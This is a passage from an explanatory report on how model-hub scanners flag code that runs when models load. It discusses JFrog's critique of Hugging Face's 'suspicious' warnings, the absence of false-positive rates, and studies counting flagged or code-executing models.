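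JFrog criticised this kind of warning in the same article that gave the 96% figure. It counted more than 28,000 models with a "suspicious" label on Hugging Face, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users would learn to ignore the label. JFrog also cited a model that used a Lambda layer to start the Windows calculator and had received the same mild warning as thousands of harmless models.

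Hugging Face appears not to have published a false positive rate for the scanners whose results it displays. Its page on the JFrog integration, *Third-party scanner*, notes only that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

Code that runs during loading is much more common than malware. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found around 45,000 repositories across five hubs with models that run code when someone loads them, while no hub scan found more than 105 malicious models.

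Later research can repeat this ambiguity. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database as "known vulnerable" and reports that code on GitHub refers to 3,757 of them. One flagged sentiment-analysis model has had over 655,000 downloads. These figures help estimate how many projects depend on flagged models, but a warning from a scanner that ignores intent is weak evidence that any particular model contains an attack.
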